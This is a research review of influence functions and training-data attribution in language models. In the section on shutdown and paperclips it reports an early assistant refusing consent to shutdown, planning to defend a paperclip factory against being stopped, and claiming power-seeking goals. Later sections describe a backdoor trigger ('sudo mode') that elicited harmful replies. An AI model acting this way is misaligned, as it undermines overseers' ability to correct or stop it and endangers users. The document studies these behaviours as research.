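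These rankings show which layers' gradients produced each match. Grosse and colleagues went further and treated them as evidence of where a model stores generalisable information. But influence divides neatly by layer only because the approximation leaves out the links between layers. If a calculation included those links, there would be no unique way to assign the influence shared by two layers to either one.

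The researchers add that their results agree with earlier work locating knowledge in the middle layers. This claim fits the abstract matches better than the factual queries, whose influence was mainly in the upper layers. The middle-layer finding also rests on reading a few top passages, but it gives a reason not to compute influence from the final layer alone, as many earlier studies did to save time.

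### Whether the models copy their training text

When a model recites a training passage, that passage should be among the sequences that most influenced the output. Grosse and colleagues looked for such cases mainly with the word-overlap search, whose bias helps here because copied text shares many words with its source. Apart from famous quotations and similar passages, they found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph.

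The study also checked that the method could find copying. It used six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including lines from Tolstoy, Shakespeare and the Gettysburg Address, and scanned the unfiltered data for each. The most influential sequences always contained the passage, and for such quotations the top 100 sequences all contained nearly identical text in every model studied.

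This is a useful but easy positive control, because famous quotations appear so often that even a scan of 1% of the corpus will include many copies. The test doesn't show that the method would find a text that appeared only once or twice, or one that the model had heavily reworded. The researchers accept that models might have memorised text in subtler ways that the study could not detect.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary published with the study, also argues that the model does not seem to be reciting individual training examples, because the influence of any one sequence is much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. Low scores are evidence against copying from a single source, but the model could still be reciting text that appears many times, since one more copy of a sentence barely changes a model that has already seen many. Among the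 famous quotations, for example, the top sequence for the Tolstoy line contained the line word for word but scored only 0.009. The case against copying in ordinary replies therefore depends mostly on the fact that the searches found no matching passages.

### Word order and invented facts

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential training sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently put the description of the office before the name. That order might have been more common in the training text, so they tested it with sentences about invented facts. In one query, the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and in another, a substance called gleem was made of hydrogenium and oxium. They wrote artificial training sequences and computed how much each would influence the query if it were added to the training data.

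| Artificial sequence | Estimated influence |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the name after the description | Stays high |
| Name removed | Falls almost to zero |
| Meaning changed | Falls |
| Unrelated text | Almost zero |
| Name before the description | Falls considerably |
| Name alone, with the description removed from the reversed sentence | About the same as for the reversed sentence |

The last two rows show that a reversed sentence such as "Zorald Pfaff was the first president of the Republic of Astrobia" kept some influence, and that deleting everything related to the presidency did not change that influence. The remaining influence therefore came from the name itself, and the estimate gave no weight to the connection between the name and the office.

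The researchers saw the same effect in translation. For a query that gave an English paragraph followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the top 100 sequences also had English first. They took one of the top sequences, modified it slightly and put the Mandarin before the English. Its score fell from 0.116 to 0.030, although the content was identical. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English half added little once it came second. They report that scores fell by at least a factor of ten across the sequences they tested, but the score in their printed example fell by only about a factor of four.

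The 2023 study suggests why a training sentence that begins with George Washington may have little influence on a query that requires the model to produce his name. A model first processes a phrase in its lower layers and forms its detailed prediction of the next words in its upper layers. Training on the sentence would then mainly update what the lower layers hold about Washington, but the query needs the upper layers to produce his name. Since the layers do not share weights, updating the lower layers would not directly change the upper ones.

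The word-order experiment was the only controlled manipulation in the study, but the researchers varied the input to the influence estimate, not a model's training. A model might learn to use a fact in both directions through coordinated changes in several layers, which the influence calculation cannot capture, just as it cannot capture the formation of induction heads. The near-zero scores could therefore arise because the model fails to learn the reversed fact or because the estimate cannot detect such learning. Grosse and colleagues state that the experiments concern influence functions and that full training might generalise across word order. Grosse noted that they had published the finding without retraining any networks, a test that other researchers soon carried out.

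### Shutdown, paperclips and imitation

The most discussed queries came from an early version of the assistant that sometimes spoke like a dangerous AI from fiction. In one conversation, it refused to consent to being shut down. In another, a user asked for a plan to make many paperclips and told it to think like a superintelligent agent. The assistant proposed building a massive automated factory, defending it against attempts to stop production, and continuing until resources ran out. This resembles the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal regardless of the consequences. In a third conversation, the assistant said its goals were to gain power and resources.

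Grosse and colleagues report that the largest model's most influential sequences for the shutdown query were mostly science fiction about humanlike AI, often involving some desire for self-preservation. Their leading example fits that description loosely. A crew member suspects that the computer, Hal, is lonely, and Hal says it is sorry that the crew cannot stay. Grosse pointed out that Hal is not trying to prevent a shutdown in this scene.

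For the paperclip and power-seeking queries, the study describes the most influential sequences as almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The five printed for the paperclip query are somewhat more varied. Two discuss machines that turn everything into paperclips, and a third is about self-aware AI. The other two are a philosophical argument that we may be living in a computer simulation and an interview about abolishing suffering. Both mention future superhuman beings, but neither printed excerpt is about AI catastrophe.

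The researchers inferred from these lists that the assistant was imitating examples and descriptions of how such characters behave. They found no near-identical sentences in the training data, so they think the imitation happened at an abstract level. They also considered whether the replies came from the model representing an agent with goals and working out a plan to achieve them. In that case, they would have expected to see training sequences about complex plans, but they saw none.

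They describe this as weak evidence against planning and acknowledge the main objection, that a general ability to plan could come from many examples, each with too little influence to rank among the most influential. They still prefer imitation as the simpler explanation.

The lists are also hard to use for deciding whether the model was imitating a character or planning on its behalf. The score measures what would make a particular set of words more likely, and the words here are about paperclips, factories and threats to production. Text on those subjects could score highly in either case, because a planner would also need to know about them. Finding AI-risk essays at the top is good evidence about where the theme came from, but much weaker evidence about the process that turned the theme into a reply. The scores also come from pretrained models smaller than the assistant, so they could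 not reveal anything that fine-tuning added.

Grosse mentioned that the assistant did not give the same sort of response when someone asked about staplers instead of paperclips. A general tendency to plan ruthlessly for any production goal should apply equally to staplers, whereas a character learned from essays about paperclips might not. This may be better evidence for imitation than the influence scores, because it relies only on the assistant's outputs and not on the scores' accuracy.

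## Tests of whether influence finds the responsible training data in language models

Grosse and colleagues could only judge whether the top sequences looked relevant. *Under the Influence*, from a group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a test with a known answer. The researchers chose a property that a model would probably have to learn from particular sentences, such as a grammatical rule or a fact. They trained one model with those sentences and another without them. If only the first model learned the property, they checked whether influence scores identified the sentences missing from the second model's training data.

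### Grammar and facts with a known source

The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2, with 125 million and 356 million parameters, from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. They tested grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is correct. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

The table shows the four patterns and the results with the most training data. Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question. The last column counts the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

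| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, pattern removed | Pairs only the full model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 |
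| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 |

For facts, they also trained models on Wikipedia, because their main corpus contained few of the facts in the benchmark. For each fact the model had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence that named both entities. If an entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they also removed the sentences that named it without the other. The model trained on all of Wikipedia had learned 659 of the facts, and the model trained on the filtered text still got 398 of them right.

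That left 261 facts as queries for the influence test, but chance may account for many of them. The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. The researchers attribute this to the removal of competing answers. For example, removing "Warsaw" can let the model answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic. However, the two models also saw their training data in different orders, and random differences between runs should produce about as many gains as losses. If all 158 gains were random, around 60% of the 261 losses could be too. The problem is smaller for reflexive pronouns, where the counts were 354 losses and 103 gains.

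### The contrast score

An ordinary influence score for "The boy hurt himself" can be high for training text about boys or injuries, as well as for text with reflexive pronouns. To isolate the pronoun, the researchers scored each training sentence z by a difference:

contrast of z = influence of z on the correct sentence − influence of z on the incorrect sentence

Here a higher influence means that training on z makes the test sentence more likely. Suppose a training sentence about an injured boy scores 0.30 for the correct test sentence and 0.29 for the incorrect one, while a training sentence about a king who crowned himself scores 0.20 and 0.05. The injured boy ranks first if we use only the score for the correct sentence, but the king ranks first, by 0.15 to 0.01, if we subtract the score for the incorrect one, because the subtraction cancels the influence common to both test sentences.

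Someone investigating a chatbot's reply usually has no incorrect version whose score they can subtract. The researchers therefore also ranked the training data by its influence on the correct sentence alone. This gave similar results for "there" quantifiers, question word order and facts, but found considerably fewer of the target sentences for reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items. The 2023 study used scores without this subtraction, so its lists may mix text responsible for the behaviour of interest with text that matches the rest of the reply.

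### How many of the top ten contained the pattern

For each query, the researchers ranked about 5 million sentences by contrast and counted how many of the top ten had the target property. The table gives the average percentage for the grammatical patterns, using only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Gradient similarity is the version without curvature.

| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
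|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, the best result was 35% on the main corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Even 26% is far better than chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts made up only 1.2% of the Wikipedia corpus in total.

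In nearly every setting, precision was also higher for queries that depended on the removed data than for other queries. This suggests that the scores partly reflect what the model learned, not just the wording of the query. But the difference was small for reflexive pronouns and question word order.

The researchers compared these results with those of BM25, a standard keyword search much like the word-overlap search in the 2023 study. With the same subtraction, BM25 found reflexive pronouns 100% of the time. It matched K-FAC on question word order and did worse than the best influence method on everything else.

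The test's design almost guaranteed BM25's perfect score. Subtracting "The boy hurt herself" from "The boy hurt himself" leaves only "himself", and the researchers had identified the target sentences by searching for reflexive pronouns. The score therefore isn't evidence that keyword search explains how the model learned the rule. But it does make K-FAC's 30% look weak, since about 70% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten had no reflexive pronoun.

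The subtraction puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only the country, so a sentence about France scores much the same whether or not it mentions Paris. BM25 did considerably better on facts when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone. Influence's advantage over keyword search therefore depends partly on the scoring rule.

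The percentages are also less exact than they look. Two of the grammatical results come from 33 and 69 queries, and the researchers trained with only one random seed. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences that the filter for question word order picked had that pattern, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences with it.

### What the other top sentences contained

Most of K-FAC's other top sentences for grammar contained part of the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For negative polarity items, some sentences had only a negation and others only a polarity word. A model could plausibly learn from such partial cues, but they are so common in ordinary text that some would appear in almost any list of ten sentences.

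Even the sentences that did contain the pattern usually shared the query's specific pronoun or polarity item. With the most training data, 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found contained the same pronoun as the query, and 79% of the sentences it found with negative polarity items contained the same item. The scores might mostly reflect shared words, or small models might learn the rule separately for each word. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

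For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences from Wikipedia named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. In a separate count, 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to normalising the gradients, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence. Other top sentences gave the same relation for a different country, or contained the words "capital of" without either name.

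The scoring may also have counted some relevant sentences as misses. The researchers had removed many sentences that named only one entity, which might have helped make the model forget the fact. But their precision calculation counted only sentences naming both entities as correct.

### Text that states a fact and text that affects the prediction

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), who developed TrackStar, found the same mismatch at a much larger scale. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text and scored every candidate passage without first filtering by shared words. One query asked the model to complete a sentence about the birthplace of the painter Jacques-Louis David, and the top passage did state that he was born in Paris.

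Overall, TrackStar was better than BM25 at finding passages that affected the prediction, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact. Chang and colleagues measured a passage's effect by training the finished model on it for one more step and checking how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Some influential passages supported the answer without stating the fact, for example by reinforcing a common name or the usual type of answer.

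The gradient of the training loss helps to explain how a sentence that doesn't state a fact can get a higher influence score than one that does. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p, the gradient's pull towards that word is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the model already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 in a sentence about David's birthplace, so another copy of that sentence pulls with a strength of only 0.01. A sentence about a less familiar painter born in Paris, where the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, pulls with a strength of 0.8. If just 5% of that pull carries over to the question about David, it contributes 0.04, four times as much as the sentence that states the answer. Normalising the gradients reduces this effect but may not remove it, because the other words in a passage also contribute to the gradient's length.

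The 398 facts that survived filtering in the Copenhagen experiment also suggest that a model can often get a fact right without training on a sentence that states it. The filter may have missed some statements with unusual names, and the model may have guessed some answers from general patterns. Either way, a method that doesn't retrieve a statement of the fact may still have found the text behind the prediction.

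If the passages ranked most influential don't state the fact a model recalls, that does not show that influence found the responsible training data, because a random passage usually doesn't state the fact either. Only changing the training data, or training the model further, can show whether a passage matters. One extra training step on a finished model measures how sensitive the model is to the passage, not how much the passage contributed during the original training.

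### Retraining without indirect evidence

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study by researchers at Yale, tests the effect of influential text by removing it and retraining from scratch. The researchers trained five small language models, each with 67 million parameters and differing only in their starting weights, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used handwritten rules to set aside the direct evidence, the sentences that contain the construction itself. They then took the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as indirect evidence.

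Their influence score starts from the margin m, the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. They calculated the influence of each training sentence on

log(1 + e^(−m))

averaged over hundreds of pairs. Like the contrast score, this depends on the difference between the two sentences. It also gives more weight to pairs on which the model is undecided. A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, while a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05.

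The researchers removed the indirect evidence and retrained each model with the same starting weights and data order. For comparison, they also trained models without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. They measured accuracy on pairs they had not used to calculate influence. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

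Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. Shared vocabulary does not explain this well, because removing the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores lowered accuracy less. The indirect evidence typically met 4.7 times as many of the structural conditions in the researchers' rules as the random sentences did.

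These results are strong evidence that influence scores can find texts that matter as a group, but weaker evidence that the scores rank individual texts correctly, since the test would come out much the same if the order within the 60,000 were wrong. The researchers also state that the experiment does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect. They did not compare EK-FAC with a simpler gradient method, so it is unknown how much the curvature estimate contributed.

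Some of the evidence that the study classes as indirect is fairly direct. One test pair includes the sentence "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", where the pronoun has to agree with "patients" and not with "couch". The study counts "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect evidence, although it also contains a reflexive pronoun that agrees with its subject. It passed the filter because the subject has no relative clause.

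For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But the researchers chose the indirect sentences for their high influence and sampled the direct ones at random, and many other direct examples stayed in the training data. The result therefore doesn't mean that direct evidence matters less per sentence.

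The largest drops were mostly on phenomena that the models had barely learned. On one, the original models were right only 31% of the time, which is below chance. The test pairs also come from templates with a small vocabulary, and the pairs used to compute influence share those templates with the held-out pairs. The researchers acknowledge that, for weakly learned phenomena, removing influential text may change how the model handles the templates rather than its knowledge of grammar.

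### Negative results after fine-tuning

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They tested two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. All their experiments used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed, so the results do not directly apply to pretraining. They tested LiSSA, DataInf (a faster approximation) and a gradient dot product without curvature, but not EK-FAC. They compared these methods with a baseline, RepSim, which finds training examples that produce similar internal activations in the model.

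The tests used three kinds of task. The first was to trace a harmful reply to harmful examples hidden among ordinary ones. The second was to match a test example with training examples of the same class, such as the same emotion, sentence transformation or type of calculation. For the third, the model was trained to give harmful replies when a request contained a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode", and the task was to find training examples with the same phrase. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked example was of the expected kind, for Llama 2.

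| Task | No curvature | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Five trigger phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

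When 8% of the examples were harmful, LiSSA was right only 0.3% of the time, compared with the 8% expected from random choice, so it must have systematically favoured ordinary examples. One possible reason is that a few examples with very large gradients ranked highly for almost every query.

A training example can be of the expected kind without having caused the output. RepSim ranks examples by similarity, so it has an advantage when similarity defines the right answer. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples that each method selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, RepSim's selections produced more accurate models. For arithmetic, all the selections worked about equally well. This test measures how useful the examples are for training, which is related to, but different from, whether they caused a particular output.

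#### The proposed causes

Li and colleagues proposed three causes. The first is that when the Hessian has low rank (the loss is curved in only a few directions), the inverse curvature matrix is close to 1/λ times the identity, which would reduce the calculation to a dot product of gradients. Low rank alone doesn't justify this approximation, because it can be far off in the curved directions. With damping λ of 0.1, a direction of curvature 10 gets a multiplier of 1/10.1, or about 0.1, whereas the identity approximation would give it 10. Training gradients tend to lie in the curved directions, so the difference can matter a great deal. Even so, LiSSA's results were almost the same as those without curvature, which suggests that its curvature correction had little effect in these experiments.

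Their second explanation is that fine-tuning may not reach a stable minimum. The accuracy of the influence methods varied during training, while RepSim's stayed high.

A change in a model's weights does not necessarily reflect a change in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful or harmless data moved Llama 2's weights the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, so their weights had moved in nearly perpendicular directions, a difference that distance from the original model does not capture. The usual influence score is a dot product, so it does take direction into account.

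#### A test with the opposite result

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) found that some gradient methods did better than RepSim at finding 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000, using a model with a billion parameters. Each method's score was the area under its precision–recall curve, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. LESS, which compares normalised gradients of the LoRA weights, scored 0.66. Another gradient similarity method scored 0.63, RepSim 0.40, BM25 0.29 and DataInf 0.15.

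LESS does not use an inverse Hessian, so these results do not validate the full influence formula. But they show that gradients can contain useful information that DataInf misses. Normalisation may be part of the reason. The models and data also differed from those in the earlier study, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. Kachler and colleagues did not retrain their model without the examples they found.

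### Influence on a trait instead of a reply

Some irrelevant-looking matches may come from the choice of query rather than the influence calculation, because the usual score covers the entire reply, including incidental details. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, calculated influence on a trait instead. They represented the trait by a direction v in the model's internal activations. If a(x) stands for the activations on a text x, they replaced the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of

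v · a(x)

which measures how strongly the text activates the trait. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

A model that had learned to give malicious advice illustrates the difference between standard influence and concept influence. When asked about revenge, it recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Standard influence pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Concept influence, computed for an "evil" trait, pointed to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This is only one example, and the standard score was not necessarily wrong, because text about legal terms may well have made the legal wording in the reply more likely.

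The retraining experiments are better evidence. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half ordinary examples and half harmful or incorrect ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples with each method, removed those with the highest scores and fine-tuned again. Another language model judged how "evil" the new model's replies were. Removing the examples ranked highest by standard influence with EK-FAC reduced the trait, and removing those ranked highest by concept influence reduced it more on all four datasets. Standard influence can therefore find fine-tuning data that affects a broad trait, even if the examples it ranks highest for a particular reply look generic.

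The advantage was less clear with real data. The researchers fine-tuned another model on a public collection of conversations, using only the examples that each method rated safest. Concept influence did slightly worse than standard influence with very small selections, but better once the selection exceeded 10% of the data. The best result came from a much simpler method, which measures how strongly each training example activates the trait and uses no gradients. With only 5% of the data, it matched the full dataset on a test of conversational ability and reduced the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. The method was also about 20 times faster.

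### How far attribution methods agree

The choice of attribution method matters more when methods rank the training data differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA for five tasks. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, text embeddings from separate models, or shared words. Agreement between the families was low, and the correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible.

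Even among gradient-based methods, scores with and without the inverse Hessian had a negligible average rank correlation. But one method's scores could often predict which of two examples the other would rank higher. The researchers concluded that methods may produce different overall rankings while still agreeing on the relative importance of individual examples.

That conclusion is hard to accept, because an overall ranking consists of such pairwise comparisons. Kendall's correlation, one of the measures they used, is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. If two methods agree on 75% of pairs, their correlation is 0.5. But the prediction test lets the direction of the relationship change from query to query. If two methods give identical rankings for half the queries and exactly opposite rankings for the other half, their average correlation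 is zero, yet each predicts the other perfectly once the direction for each query is known. High predictability therefore doesn't show that one method can replace the other.

Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models, so their results don't show which method is more accurate. Two methods can also disagree considerably and still both be useful, as *Under the Influence* suggests. It compares several ways of applying the same kind of curvature estimate, including a version of the query batching used in the 2023 study. Query batching's rankings of training sentences had a Spearman correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others, yet its precision in finding the target sentences was at most 6 percentage points below the best version. The comparison used only 16 pairs of sentences for each grammatical pattern.

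## Independent evidence on the 2023 findings

The 2023 study's conclusions rest on influence scores, so a second study that uses the same kind of scores could repeat any errors. Experiments that change a model's training data and then measure its behaviour are better evidence. Researchers have used such experiments to test some, but not all, of the study's main claims.

### Word order

Grosse and colleagues estimated that a training sentence has almost no influence on a query that puts its two halves in the opposite order. At about the same time, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models fail to learn facts in reverse. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave the name first and 30 that gave the description first.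 Each fact came in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts can be reversed.

The researchers then asked the models about the one-directional facts in both directions, using new wording. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model (175 billion parameters).

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
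|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Accuracy could miss partial learning, so they also checked whether training on "name, then description" made the correct name more probable when the model saw the description. In three runs at each of four model sizes, they compared the correct name's probability with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. The model had seen both names in training, so familiarity with the names could not affect the comparison. The difference was never statistically significant, and in 11 of the 12 runs the correct name was slightly less probable on average.

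Berglund and colleagues tried other training settings, a different model family and a dataset more than ten times as large, but the models still failed to reverse facts learned in training. They could easily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so they were capable of the necessary logic but did not apply it to what they had learned.

The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence than the influence scores, which might be near zero simply because the linear calculation misses coordinated changes across layers. Fine-tuning lets all the weights change together, and the model still did not give the reversed answers. So for these facts, the failure is in the model and not just in the estimate.

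The same failure occurs in pretraining, not only in fine-tuning on a few dozen invented facts. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found that the models completely failed to generalise in reverse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because many facts are too rare to appear in both orders.

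Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the name of one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

#### When the effect weakens

Later experiments show that the effect depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions.

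Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several training objectives that help models reverse a fact. They found that reversal works only if training makes the model predict the entity it will later be asked for. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries. This fits Grosse and colleagues' explanation that learning to predict what follows a name does not teach a model to produce the name.

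The meaning of the relation does not seem to be the obstacle. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. Under suitable training conditions, a model trained on the statement that A is the father of B could answer "Who is the son of A?" with more than 95% accuracy, although the text never stated that B was A's son. This question requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question put B first. This drop did not occur in diffusion language models, which do not generate text from left to right.

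A model can learn to reverse facts without training on any reversed ones. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the fine-tuning data. A model with a billion parameters then got 50% of reversed questions right, compared with almost none when it trained only on the original facts.

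They prove that this can work in a one-layer model, and a two-by-two matrix illustrates why. Each entry measures how strongly one name leads the model to output another. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob sets the entry from Alice to Bob to 1. Let x be the entry from Bob to Alice. Under the conditions of the proof, training favours the matrix whose singular values have the smallest sum. If the entries from each name to itself are 0, that sum is 1 + |x|, so training leaves x at 0 and the model never learns the reverse. The added statements set the entries from each name to itself to 1. The sum is then about 2.24 when x is 0 but only 2 when x is 1, so the favoured solution includes the reverse link. The full proof also includes the words for the relation, but it assumes that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite representations.

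The added statements also make the model predict the name Alice, so the result is compatible with the condition that Coda-Forno and colleagues identified. The result shows that a sentence's effect on a reversed query depends on the rest of the training data. The near-zero influence in the 2023 study is therefore not a fixed property of reversed sentences.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that training a model to write out intermediate steps before answering also helps. The model did better on the invented celebrities by recalling a candidate's description and checking it against the question, because it had learned the facts in that direction, from name to description. It still did worse than a model that had the facts in its prompt.

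The effect is much smaller for well-documented facts in recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts it had retained, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. When the model could reason first, the gap fell from 9 points to 2.

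Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. But multiple choice is weak evidence for this. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can use the band's name to recall where it first played, which requires only the forward association. The training data probably also stated many of these facts in both orders, which would hide a failure to generalise.

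Intervention experiments support the word-order finding for facts, as long as the model trains from left to right on text that states each fact in only one order. The 2023 study reported the same pattern for translation between English and Mandarin, but none of the intervention experiments tested that.

### More abstract influence in larger models

The closest follow-up to the claim about abstraction is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems. The problems involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving linear equations.

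If a model solves mathematical problems by retrieving stored answers, the influential documents should contain those answers. For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, although the larger model's questions were more obscure. For the mathematical problems, the researchers found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Yet for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, the sample did contain answers to individual steps, in documents outside the top 500.

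The influential documents more often showed how to solve a problem of the same kind. A document that influenced one slope calculation also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues tested whether similar wording caused this correlation by using control questions that looked like the problems but required no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared with these questions, although the researchers attribute some of the original correlation to how the solutions were formatted.

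These results support the idea that influence can reflect a shared method, but they are weaker evidence about model size. The clearest comparison uses 20 slope problems that both models answered. Documents that explained or coded the calculation appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. But the 20 problems are not independent tests, because the same 8 documents accounted for all 51 appearances in the larger model.

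The study is also not fully independent of the 2023 one. Juhan Bae worked on both. Both leave out the attention layers, treat the other layers as independent and search only a sample of the pretraining data. If EK-FAC favours documents with a similar theme or format for reasons unrelated to their effect on the model, both studies would have the same bias. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned these calculations from rare documents that the sample missed, but they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

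They did run one retraining experiment, in which they removed influential examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on reasoning and reading tasks fell more than when they removed random examples or ones chosen by gradient similarity. This supports using EK-FAC to find useful fine-tuning data, but it does not test whether the procedural documents taught the pretrained models to calculate slopes.

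In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), training models first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms improved their later training on language, code and mathematics. This shows that data without any relevant content can help a model learn. Despite its similar name, the intervention doesn't test what Ruis and colleagues found, because the abstract data were not the kind of worked solutions they identified.

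#### Whether data affects small and large models alike

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that changes in training data usually affect small and large language models similarly, although one might expect the effects to differ if small models learn from shared phrases and large models from shared themes. They trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten data mixtures and measured the loss on six test sets. The mixtures that gave a 760-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for a 57-million-parameter model trained with 175 times less computation. The relationship was weaker for the smallest models on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

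This result and the 2023 study's can both be true, even though the 2023 study found drastic differences between model sizes. Suppose one data mixture consists of well-edited articles and another of garbled web pages. A small model and a large one will probably both do better with the articles, even if the small one mainly learns phrases from them and the large one learns ideas. The same mixture can therefore be better for both models even when different passages explain a particular reply from each.

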